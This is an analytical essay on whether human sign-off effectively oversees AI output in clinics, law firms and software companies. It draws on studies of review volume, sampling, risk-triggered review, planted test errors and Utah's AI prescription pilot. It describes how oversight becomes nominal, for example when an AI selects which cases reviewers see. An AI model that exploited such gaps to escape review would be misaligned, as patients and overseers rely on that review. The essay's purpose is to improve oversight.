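AI drafts save little time if doctors check them properly. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts shortened response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds. This implies that a reply took nearly five minutes without a draft and about four and a half with one. A doctor who answered 30 messages a day would save about ten minutes.

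AI drafts may even cost doctors time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. The researchers built a tool to compare AI replies with real ones, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the AI's version than writing their own. But this result comes from comparing texts, and the NYU study, which looked at response times, found a small saving.

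If the NYU figures are typical, a doctor who checks each draft carefully saves 20 seconds, while one who glances at it for ten seconds before sending it saves more than four and a half minutes. Nearly all the time that AI drafts could save therefore comes from not checking them. An employer that buys the software and expects doctors to answer twice as many messages is in effect telling them to read less, even if its policy requires them to review every draft.

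### A signature can fail without any time pressure

Lawyers have also signed off on AI output without checking it when they had only one document to review. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT and trusted its results. The other signed the filing without reading any of the cases because he trusted his colleague.

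Courts have sanctioned many other lawyers for invented citations since then, so the threat of a penalty doesn't make everyone check. It may still make most lawyers check, but we can't tell from the sanctions, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer found a fake case and took it out.

Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, because the other side's lawyers can look up whether a case exists and have a strong incentive to do so. A patient who gets a wrong answer from her doctor has no opponent checking the reply, and may never find out. The errors discovered in law are therefore a poor guide to how many go uncaught in medicine, or to how often lawyers approve subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument.

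### Twice as much code and less human review

Software companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what, so they offer the best data on how review changes when output grows. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then it was labeling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

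| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The pull requests were also longer. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

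Humans reviewed more pull requests in total but fell much further behind. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterward. The number that a human reviewed rose from 89 to about 210, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 100.

Volume seems to explain this better than automation bias does. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. After the company set its target, the AI-labeled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval. When reviewers did look at AI's work, they apparently looked at least as closely as they did at other work. The comparison isn't conclusive, however, because the company may have applied the label to certain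 kinds of work.

### Why didn't more changes get reverted?

Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas we would expect it to rise if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. This could mean that the remaining review was adequate, that the AI's code was good, or that reverts are an insensitive measure.

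Review may well have been adequate. The automated tools covered more pull requests than humans ever had, and they could have caught many of the faults that humans no longer looked for. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless either, since the reviewer may have read the change and found nothing wrong. But if the tools were catching the faults, the result supports automated review and gives little support to human sign-off.

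The code may also have been good. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was added to the codebase. He and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because they couldn't see whether the fix was in the same part of the code as the AI-written change.

The revert rate is certainly an insensitive measure. Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and they often fix it with a new change instead. At April 2026 usage levels, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. They can't tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that AI had introduced. If many of the bugs were new, the revert rate did not show the problem.

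Even a perfect count of the faults that get through review might not show that review had become weaker. Suppose that 10% of changes are faulty, and that reviewers catch half the faults in the changes they comment on and none in the rest. If they comment on 39% of changes, about 8.1 faulty changes per 100 get through. If they comment on only 21%, they catch nearly 50% fewer faults, and about 9.0 get through. But if AI also reduces the share of faulty changes from 10% to 9%, the number that get through returns to about 8.1.

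The repeal of physician supervision requirements presents the same difficulty, since better access to care could offset worse care. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn much more by having experienced engineers closely review a random sample of the changes that people approved without comment.

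Even at a constant fault rate, a developer who submits twice as many changes puts twice as many faults into the product. For a company that sells customer service software, twice as many features may justify the extra faults. In a hospital, twice as many harmed patients would be harder to accept, even if the hospital had treated twice as many people.

### Is one company typical?

The company in He and colleagues' study had set an aggressive target and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its code review may have been under unusual strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter and found a milder pattern. A human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and that share stayed the same from early 2024 onward. The share was typically about eight percentage points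 lower for pull requests with signs of AI.

That gap disappeared when the study weighted each contributor equally, so a small number of very productive people probably account for it. Humans reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from a group the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many AI agents at once. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

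Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code, both on changes with signs of AI and on those without. One possible reason is that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, and a large volume of AI-written code leaves less for everything else. If so, comparing AI-written with human-written changes will understate the effect of AI on review, because review of both gets worse.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the accepted changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the author. The review rate is much lower than the 80% above, probably because of the kinds of project involved. Many open-source projects have only one or two active maintainers and nobody else to ask.

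The more worrying result in *On Autopilot?* is that, with AI, contributors who had written little of a project's code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Without AI, the pattern was the reverse. Pennsylvania and Hawaii concentrate chart review on new PAs because they are the most likely to make mistakes. Reviewers of the AI-assisted code did the opposite, even though newcomers know the least about the code and are the least able to spot an AI's errors. Perhaps AI makes a newcomer's work look as polished as an expert's, and reviewers had been using polish as a sign of competence.

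### Clinics where AI drafts the diagnosis

Some clinics now use AI for the central part of a doctor's work. At Akido, a Los Angeles company, a system called ScopeAI guides the conversation with the patient and proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. Akido (2026) says it is building the first "AI-native" health system in the United States. Pennic (2026), in *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI*, reports that the company is extending ScopeAI across 100 clinics, virtual care and field medicine, serving a million patients in California, New York City and Rhode Island.

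A physician still has to approve the plan, but accounts differ on when. Web Summit's *Solving humanity's healthcare crisis means turning to AI*, which describes a demonstration by Akido, reports that a physician reviews and modifies the draft "in real-time". MIT Technology Review has described physicians approving the AI's recommendations after the visit. Akido may have changed its practice or may do both.

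A physician who reviews the plan while the patient is still in the room can have someone ask another question or feel for a lump, but one who reviews it that evening has only the AI's summary of a conversation the AI directed. If ScopeAI never asked about chest pain, the summary may contain nothing to suggest that it should have. In the demonstration, the person with the patient was a "non-clinical concierge", who couldn't be expected to notice such an omission.

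Visits last 45 minutes, according to Web Summit, which is long for American primary care. But the patient spends that time with the assistant and the AI, and the physician may spend far less. A physician who did nothing else would have at most nine minutes per patient when covering five assistants working at once, three minutes with 15, and one minute with 45.

These ratios are illustrative, but an AI system that conducts the visit does save money mainly by letting one physician cover more patients, so the savings grow as the physician spends less time on each. In most places only a licensed clinician can prescribe, although Utah is testing an exception for automated refills (The Star, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). This restriction gives Akido a reason to obtain a physician's approval, but not to make sure the physician has time to disagree.

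Akido could settle much of this with data it probably already has. Its software could record how long each physician had a case open, whether they looked beyond the summary, and how often they changed the plan. A low rate of changes would be hard to interpret without the other two measures. If physicians changed 2% of plans after studying each for ten minutes, ScopeAI would look very good. If they spent only 15 seconds on each, the same rate would be weak evidence about ScopeAI, because they would have had little time to find errors.

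## Does the evidence on nurse practitioners and physician assistants carry over to AI?

When states stopped requiring physicians to supervise nurse practitioners (NPs), measured harm to patients changed little. Rules that make a professional approve AI output look much like those requirements, so they may have little effect on harm too. A busy professional who has to sign off on an AI system's output will probably catch few of its errors, but it doesn't follow that the output is safe without anyone reading it.

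Even the evidence about human clinicians is not settled enough to support the argument. The malpractice data don't rule out a modest increase in harm after repeal, and the study of rules for physician assistants (PAs) weakly suggested that co-signature prevents some errors. The studies show that repeal did no large, visible harm to the patients of trained clinicians, and many of those clinicians still had help.

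### Where the resemblance is close

Supervising physicians often read few charts, and professionals who approve a computer's output in bulk can read even less. Cigna's doctors, for example, spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. In both cases, the signature may come too late to help the patient, and reviewers usually depend on a record produced by the person or system they are reviewing.

A company that pays a physician to approve its AI's plans can switch to a more lenient physician, just as an NP who pays for her own supervision can. The company also has a stronger motive to switch, because careful review uses up the savings from AI.

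Volume could make sign-off on AI output less effective than chart review. Suppose a physician has one hour a day for review, spends three minutes on each item, and notices half of the errors in what she reads. If four NPs produce 80 charts a day, she reads 25% of them and catches 12.5% of the errors. If an AI produces 8,000 plans a day, she reads 0.25% of them and catches about 0.13% of the errors. A clinic would have to hire 400 NPs to produce that many charts, while a software company could do it by renting more computers.

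### What protects patients when nobody reads the chart

An NP whose supervisor never opens a chart still has graduate training and national certification. She can lose her license, and patients can sue her. She can at least sometimes tell when a case is beyond her and ask someone for help, as most NPs do. Repealing a supervision requirement leaves all of these safeguards in place, so the studies measured what the requirement added to them.

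Removing the human reviewer from an AI system leaves fewer safeguards than removing physician supervision from an NP, who still has a career to protect. Patients may be able to sue the company behind the AI, but how much this motivates the company to be careful depends on liability rules that are still in dispute. Developers can also build a system that hands uncertain cases to a human. A good system might do this more reliably than a tired clinician, but that has to be demonstrated for each system because it can't be inferred from how NPs behave.

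The same percentage reduction in errors can also prevent very different amounts of harm. Suppose sign-off averts 5% of serious errors, whether an NP or an AI makes them. If NPs would make two such errors per 1,000 visits without sign-off, dropping it adds 0.1 errors per 1,000 visits. If an AI would make 20, dropping it adds one. The comparison would reverse for an AI that made fewer serious errors than NPs, but a clinic can't learn its AI's error rate from studies of NPs.

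### One fault, thousands of patients

Every copy of an AI system can make the same mistake, whereas clinicians' mistakes differ from one person to another. If an AI handles a million visits a year and mishandles a drug interaction that comes up once in 1,000 visits, it would harm 1,000 patients. An NP who makes the same error and sees 4,000 patients a year would harm four. It would take 250 NPs to see a million patients at that rate, and they are unlikely to all make that error.

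Repetition doesn't necessarily mean more errors in total, because 250 NPs will have blind spots that the AI lacks. But it does mean that many errors can start at once. A software update can introduce a fault in every clinic on the same morning, whereas no single event makes 250 NPs forget the same drug interaction. Similarly, if Cigna's list was wrong about a test for some diagnosis, it was wrong for every patient with that diagnosis.

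Repeated faults are easier to find and fix, however. Suppose reviewers read a random 5,000 of the million visits and would notice the drug error half the time when they came across it. Their chance of noticing it at least once is

**1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92%**

Reviewing 0.5% of the visits directly prevents only 0.25% of the errors. But once reviewers find the fault, the developer may be able to fix it for everyone, which a physician who spots one NP's mistake can't do for other NPs' patients.

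This calculation assumes that each review is a fresh chance to notice the fault. If the AI's summaries leave out the patient's other drugs, a reviewer will be no more likely to notice the omission in the 5,000th summary than in the first. The benefit also depends on someone reporting the fault to the developer, because a doctor who corrects a draft without reporting the fault helps only that patient.

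### Testing before anyone gets hurt

The comparison with NPs is too pessimistic about AI in one respect, because a hospital can test an AI on thousands of stored cases before using it on patients, and again after every update. New NPs are supervised partly because nobody can test them on that many cases first.

Stored cases are better for measuring a system's usual accuracy than for ruling out rare disasters. If a system makes no dangerous errors of a particular kind in *n* representative test cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Finding no such errors in 304 cases would therefore not rule out a rate of nearly 1%, or nearly 10,000 patients in a million visits. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 cases without such an error. Stored cases also contain only what someone thought to record, so they are a poor test of whether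 the AI asks the right questions.

### When the supervisor is less accurate than the AI

Physician supervision assumes that the physician knows more than the person she supervises. That assumption is usually reasonable for a new PA with one year of clinical training, although Chan and Chen's results suggest that some NPs outperform some physicians. The assumption may be false for most supervisors of diagnostic AI.

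Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

The physicians were at some disadvantage on the hard cases. According to Park's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a report from the Korean news site inews24, they were internists and general practitioners, while real hospitals would send such patients to specialists or a team. The 36% is for physicians who could use textbooks and search the internet. Physicians without these resources scored 22%. The AI and the physicians both worked on simulated patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains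 that another language model held the case file and released information on request. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test did not establish what would happen to patients.

But the gap on emergency cases is large, and other evidence supports it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They gave an OpenAI model cases, including some from patients already treated in Beth Israel's emergency department, and graded its diagnoses at three points from triage to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors.

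Can a physician who is right 47% of the time usefully supervise an AI that is right 80% of the time? If she replaces its diagnoses with her own, accuracy falls to 47%. If she overrides it only now and then, the result depends on which cases she picks. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the chance that she corrects a wrong diagnosis, and *f* the chance that she replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one. Then

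**accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × c**

If an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 800 right, a physician who corrects 30% of the 200 wrong diagnoses gains 60 correct ones. If she also changes 10% of the right diagnoses to wrong ones, she loses 80, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If she changes only 5%, she loses 40, and accuracy rises to 82%. Review improves accuracy only when *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *c* is the share of wrong diagnoses she corrects, *f* is the share of right diagnoses she changes to wrong ones, and *a* is the AI's accuracy. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves.

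| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 83% | 4.9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

A physician who diagnoses less accurately than the AI can still meet this standard. Recognizing a mistake is often easier than making a diagnosis from scratch, and Microsoft's comparison measured only diagnosis. For example, the physician may know that the patient is allergic to the proposed drug, or see that he looks much sicker than the summary suggests.

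Safety also depends on how much harm each error causes. If she overrides a correct diagnosis of a mild virus and orders an unnecessary blood test, she does little harm, while catching a missed aneurysm could save a life. If each correction in the example prevents three times as much harm as each mistaken override causes, the 60 corrections outweigh the 80 mistakes, even though accuracy falls. Her review can also raise accuracy but increase harm if she tends to wrongly dismiss the AI's most alarming findings.

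### A direct comparison with NPs and PAs

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, a 2025 paper by Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google, tested physician oversight of a diagnostic AI alongside oversight of human clinicians. In 60 scenarios, patient actors described their symptoms by text chat to either Google's AI, an NP or PA, or a primary care physician. Neither the AI nor the clinicians could give the patient individual medical advice. Each wrote up the case, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, for a supervising physician to review later.

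The AI took better histories and wrote better summaries and plans than either group of clinicians, and the final decisions after physician review were better too. Supervising the AI took less time than physicians had needed for full consultations in earlier research.

This is encouraging for physicians who have time to read the AI's output. But the setup favored the AI, because clinicians rarely work by text chat while barred from giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Because a physician reviewed the work in all three groups, comparing them can't show how much the supervision contributed. The study also didn't test how those physicians would handle 8,000 cases a day.

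### Who gets blamed for disagreeing

A physician who supervises a nurse practitioner can get into legal trouble for paying too little attention, and a physician who reviews AI output may also have to worry about the legal risk of disagreeing with it.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had about 1,300 US adults act as jurors. Some read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and others about one who missed lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also looked at the scan and what it had found. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

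| Missed condition | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist who overruled a correct AI than one who agreed with a mistaken AI, by 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for the cancer. Agreeing with a mistaken AI protected the radiologist little more than using no AI. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate, so real verdicts could differ a lot.

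If radiologists expect this reaction, they have a reason to accept whatever the AI flags. That would help patients when the AI is right, but it would lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies when the AI raises a false alarm, a case the experiments didn't cover. In the formula above, fear of blame lowers both *f* and *c*, because a physician who stops overriding the AI spoils fewer correct answers but also fixes fewer wrong ones. At the extreme, the patient can still sue the physician, but the physician's review adds nothing to the AI's accuracy.

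Jurors tended to be more forgiving when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense, since ignoring a warning is easier to defend when the system raises many false alarms.

### Should states license AI?

Some advocates already cite NPs and PAs as a precedent for letting AI practice. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). Its summary argues that telemedicine, NPs and PAs all advanced through supervised practice and continuous improvement, and that AI should follow the same path. The bill would license companies to provide clinical services through AI and let some systems diagnose and prescribe "without the necessity of human supervision or intervention for each distinct case".

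A company would start with a two-year provisional license. It would get a full license when its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a critical essay by Azra Bihorac. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the proposal this year, but neither passed.

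Judging AI on its performance is better than counting its hours of practice, which is how states assess new NPs. The 5,400 hours Virginia requires give an NP time to learn, but an AI holding 1,000 conversations at once would log that many in five and a half hours and might learn nothing from them. The two years of supervised use could also produce the data on actual patients that the simulations lack.

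Other parts of the bill make it easy to skip that evidence. If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company gets its provisional license automatically by swearing that it qualifies. The draft posted by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), the *Clinical AI Services Act*, also makes it hard to tighten the rules later. Any new rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board. The board's four at-large members, who may come from health technology or AI, could therefore block a restriction that all the clinicians on the board wanted.

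The bill could also bring back nominal supervision. It defines the supervisor of "supervised autonomous" AI as a licensed human who "retains intervening ability". A physician who can stop the system but never looks at what it is doing appears to meet that definition, much as a North Carolina physician can meet the state's rules by being reachable by phone. Each company must also name a physician as medical director to oversee its safety protocols and quality checks. Bihorac points out that the bill exempts this physician from automatic professional liability for the AI's output. The exemption is fair to someone who can't read every case, but it removes one of the few pressures on physicians to supervise properly. The company must carry insurance, though the bill caps some damages during the provisional period.

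The precedent is weaker than the Cicero Institute suggests. NPs and PAs have been practicing since the 1960s, and states gave them independence gradually, one license holder at a time. A board that suspends an NP's license removes one clinician, but suspending an AI company's license may cut off care for a million patients at once. That could make regulators reluctant to act, though the bill requires companies to plan for such a shutdown.

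The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes all of this, and in November 2026 it announced its new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". But its position leaves some room for AI to take on clinical work. According to Bihorac, under an AMA framework from October, AI should earn clinical authority through evidence, and "licensure" means permission to perform a defined clinical function, "not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA would have a regulator approve an AI for a particular task, such as reading a certain kind of scan, whereas the Cicero bill would make the company a health care provider.

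The AMA is defending its members' work as well as their patients, just as the Cicero bill serves AI companies. But approving one task at a time fits the evidence better, because a system that diagnoses well from a written case may still be bad at deciding when to send someone to the hospital.

The AMA also wants developers of autonomous AI to accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. This policy would put the cost of a repeated fault on the company best able to fix it. The policy appears in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a proposed resolution that would have the AMA go further and draft laws against AI "providers".

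The AMA's requirements for human reviewers are harder to defend. The AMA says that, with few exceptions, a qualified human should be able to override an AI's medical decisions. It defines a qualified human as a physician trained to provide the same service without AI. For the hardest cases in Microsoft's test, that might mean a specialist whom many hospitals don't have. For routine cases, nearly any primary care physician would qualify, even one who approves each plan in 1.2 seconds.

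## What can replace a signature on every output?

Signing every output protects few people when there are more outputs than anyone can read. A regulator or hospital can use several other forms of oversight, which catch different errors.

| Design | Whose care can it correct in time? | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review with a workload cap | Every patient's | Errors visible in the record | Anything the record leaves out |
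| Random sampling | Sampled patients', if the review comes first | The system's overall error rate | Rare errors |
| Review triggered by risk or uncertainty | Patients the trigger selects | Errors in cases that look difficult | Errors in cases that look easy |
| Planted test errors | Nobody's directly | How often reviewers notice errors | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Review that shrinks as a record builds | Every patient's at first, then fewer | Whether errors are common | Rare errors, and errors from later updates |

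### Limiting how much one person reviews

US law already limits the workload of people who screen cervical smears for signs of cancer. Screeners look for a few abnormal cells among many thousands, and most slides contain none. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Congress tightened the law the next year.

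Under the federal rules that followed, a screener may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. The limit assumes an eight-hour day, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. The rules forbid laboratories from using the 100-slide limit as a performance target. Cigna did roughly the opposite when it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of their speed. The medical director who denied 121,000 claims in two months would have needed nearly five years of working days at 100 claims a day.

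A cap forces an employer with more work to hire more reviewers instead of making the existing ones read faster. For an AI that produces 8,000 treatment plans a day, a daily cap of 100 per reviewer would mean hiring 80 reviewers. That would use up much of the saving, so companies have good reason to oppose caps. A cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers read what they approve. A physician could approve her 100 plans in ten minutes, so a regulator would need to check how long she had each case open.

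### What a sample can show

The smear rules also require a second person to rescreen at least 10% of the slides that a screener called negative. The laboratory must choose some at random and include some from women at higher risk, and it can't report the results for these slides until the rescreening is finished.

This protects the women whose slides the laboratory picks, but few others. Suppose 100 of a laboratory's negative results are wrong, and a second screener would recognize 80% of them. Rescreening a random tenth of the negative slides would correct about eight. The other 92 women would still receive a wrong result, although the laboratory would learn something about how often its screeners miss abnormalities.

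How much it learns depends on the number of cases in the sample. If a share *p* of an AI's outputs are faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty output is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it contains at least one is therefore

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

The same formula gives the exact version of the 3/*n* rule. The highest fault rate at which a sample of *n* cases would have no faults at least one time in 20 is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 1.2% for 250 cases.

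| Cases reviewed | Chance of at least one fault if 1% are faulty | If 0.1% are faulty | If 0.01% are faulty | Highest rate that fits a clean sample (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 22% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | Over 99.9% | 71% | 12% | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.03% |

These figures assume that the reviewer notices every fault. If she notices only half, *p* in the formula becomes *p*/2, and a clean sample of 250 is compatible with a true fault rate of about 2.4%.

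How much reviewers learn about a system depends much more on the number of outputs they sample than on the share. Reviewing 10% of a clinic's 500 cases means reading only 50 and learning little. A company that reviews 1% of a million cases reads 10,000 and learns a lot about its system, although 99% of its patients get no review. A supervisor therefore learns least from percentage rules, like those for physician assistants' charts, when the practice is small.

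Reviewers can learn more by sampling the patients for whom an error is most likely. Suppose 2% of an AI's patients have kidney disease, and the AI mishandles a fifth of them but makes no other mistakes. A random sample of 250 patients would include only about five with kidney disease and would have a 63% chance of containing a faulty case. A sample of 15 patients with kidney disease would have a 96% chance. However, reviewers would have to suspect beforehand that the AI makes errors with these patients, so some of the sample should remain random.

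The smear rules also require a laboratory that finds a serious abnormality to re-examine the woman's negative slides from the previous five years. When a patient is harmed, a hospital could similarly check what its AI system had recommended to her beforehand, then search for other patients who got the same advice.

### Letting the AI decide what people read

Reviewers can also focus on the cases that an AI scores as high-risk. The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In one group, an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on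 the riskier images. The other group had the usual two readings.

The Lancet published the final results in January 2026. They include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. The radiologists missed some of these cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
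| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women, and the trial can't show how many.

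This is strong evidence that reviewers can do less and catch at least as much. But the AI both selected the cases and helped radiologists read them, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the selection. The trial also removed only the second reader. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram and could catch a cancer in one the AI had scored as low risk, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if nobody looked at those.

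If an AI alone chooses which cases humans review, they will never see the mistakes it is confident about. A hospital can partly fix this by also having people review a random sample of the cases the AI called safe. If they find many errors in that sample, the AI's method of choosing cases for review isn't working.

### Testing the reviewers

None of these designs works if reviewers don't notice errors. Planting errors can show whether they do. Airport security services do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells the screener afterward whether she missed one.

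A clinic could similarly plant wrong doses or forged summaries in a physician's queue and have software stop any planted order she approves. If she catches 100 of 200 planted errors, her sensitivity to errors of that kind is about 50% (95% confidence interval 43% to 57%). If she catches 10 of 20, the interval is 27% to 73%, so to get a precise estimate, a clinic would have to plant errors for months or pool its reviewers' results.

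The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also makes a sample more informative. If reviewers find errors in 0.6% of sampled outputs but catch only half of the planted errors, the true rate is probably nearer 1.2%. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. They may well be easier, because they are limited to errors that someone thought to plant.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people who searched images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planting errors makes errors more common, though it takes some of the reviewer's time. Smear screeners take an annual exam with a set of slides, which is a weaker version of this test. Because they know they are being tested, the exam measures how well they can read slides rather than how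 well they do in routine work.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a design in which review shrinks as the AI builds a track record, much as some states free nurse practitioners from supervision after enough hours. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use an AI from the company Doctronic to renew any of about 190 drugs for $4. The pilot runs in the state's regulatory sandbox, a program that lets Utah waive certain rules while a company tests a new technology (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026).

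The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It also asks her whether the drug is working and whether she has any side effects, has allergies or takes other medication. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

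Accounts of how the review shrinks disagree. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires more than that:

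| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterward |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy pills would show little about blood thinners. But 250 may still be too few. If the groups match the categories in the agreement's list of drugs, the cardiovascular group contains more than 40 drugs, and 250 prescriptions would average about six for each.

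A physician's name will stay on every prescription, even in the phases when no physician looks at it first. In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient, though patients can still sue. In effect, Utah has authorized nominal supervision in writing, which is at least less misleading than a rule that implies somebody read the case.

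### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations at first review. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. Across both reviews, physicians accepted 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. The table gives these results per 1,000 cases.

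| What happened | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on, physician agreed it should | 193 |
| AI passed the case on, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is generous. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 91% that the first physicians accepted, and objected to one in 20, both physicians would have accepted only about 86% of the renewals.

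The choice matters because the state will soon have to apply such a cutoff. Nolla Health, a newer pilot that treats acne, needs at least 95% agreement between its AI and physicians before it can reduce physician review. Under that cutoff, Doctronic would pass at 97% and fail at 91%. Nolla must also have two physicians independently review every prescription in its first stage, which avoids the problem.

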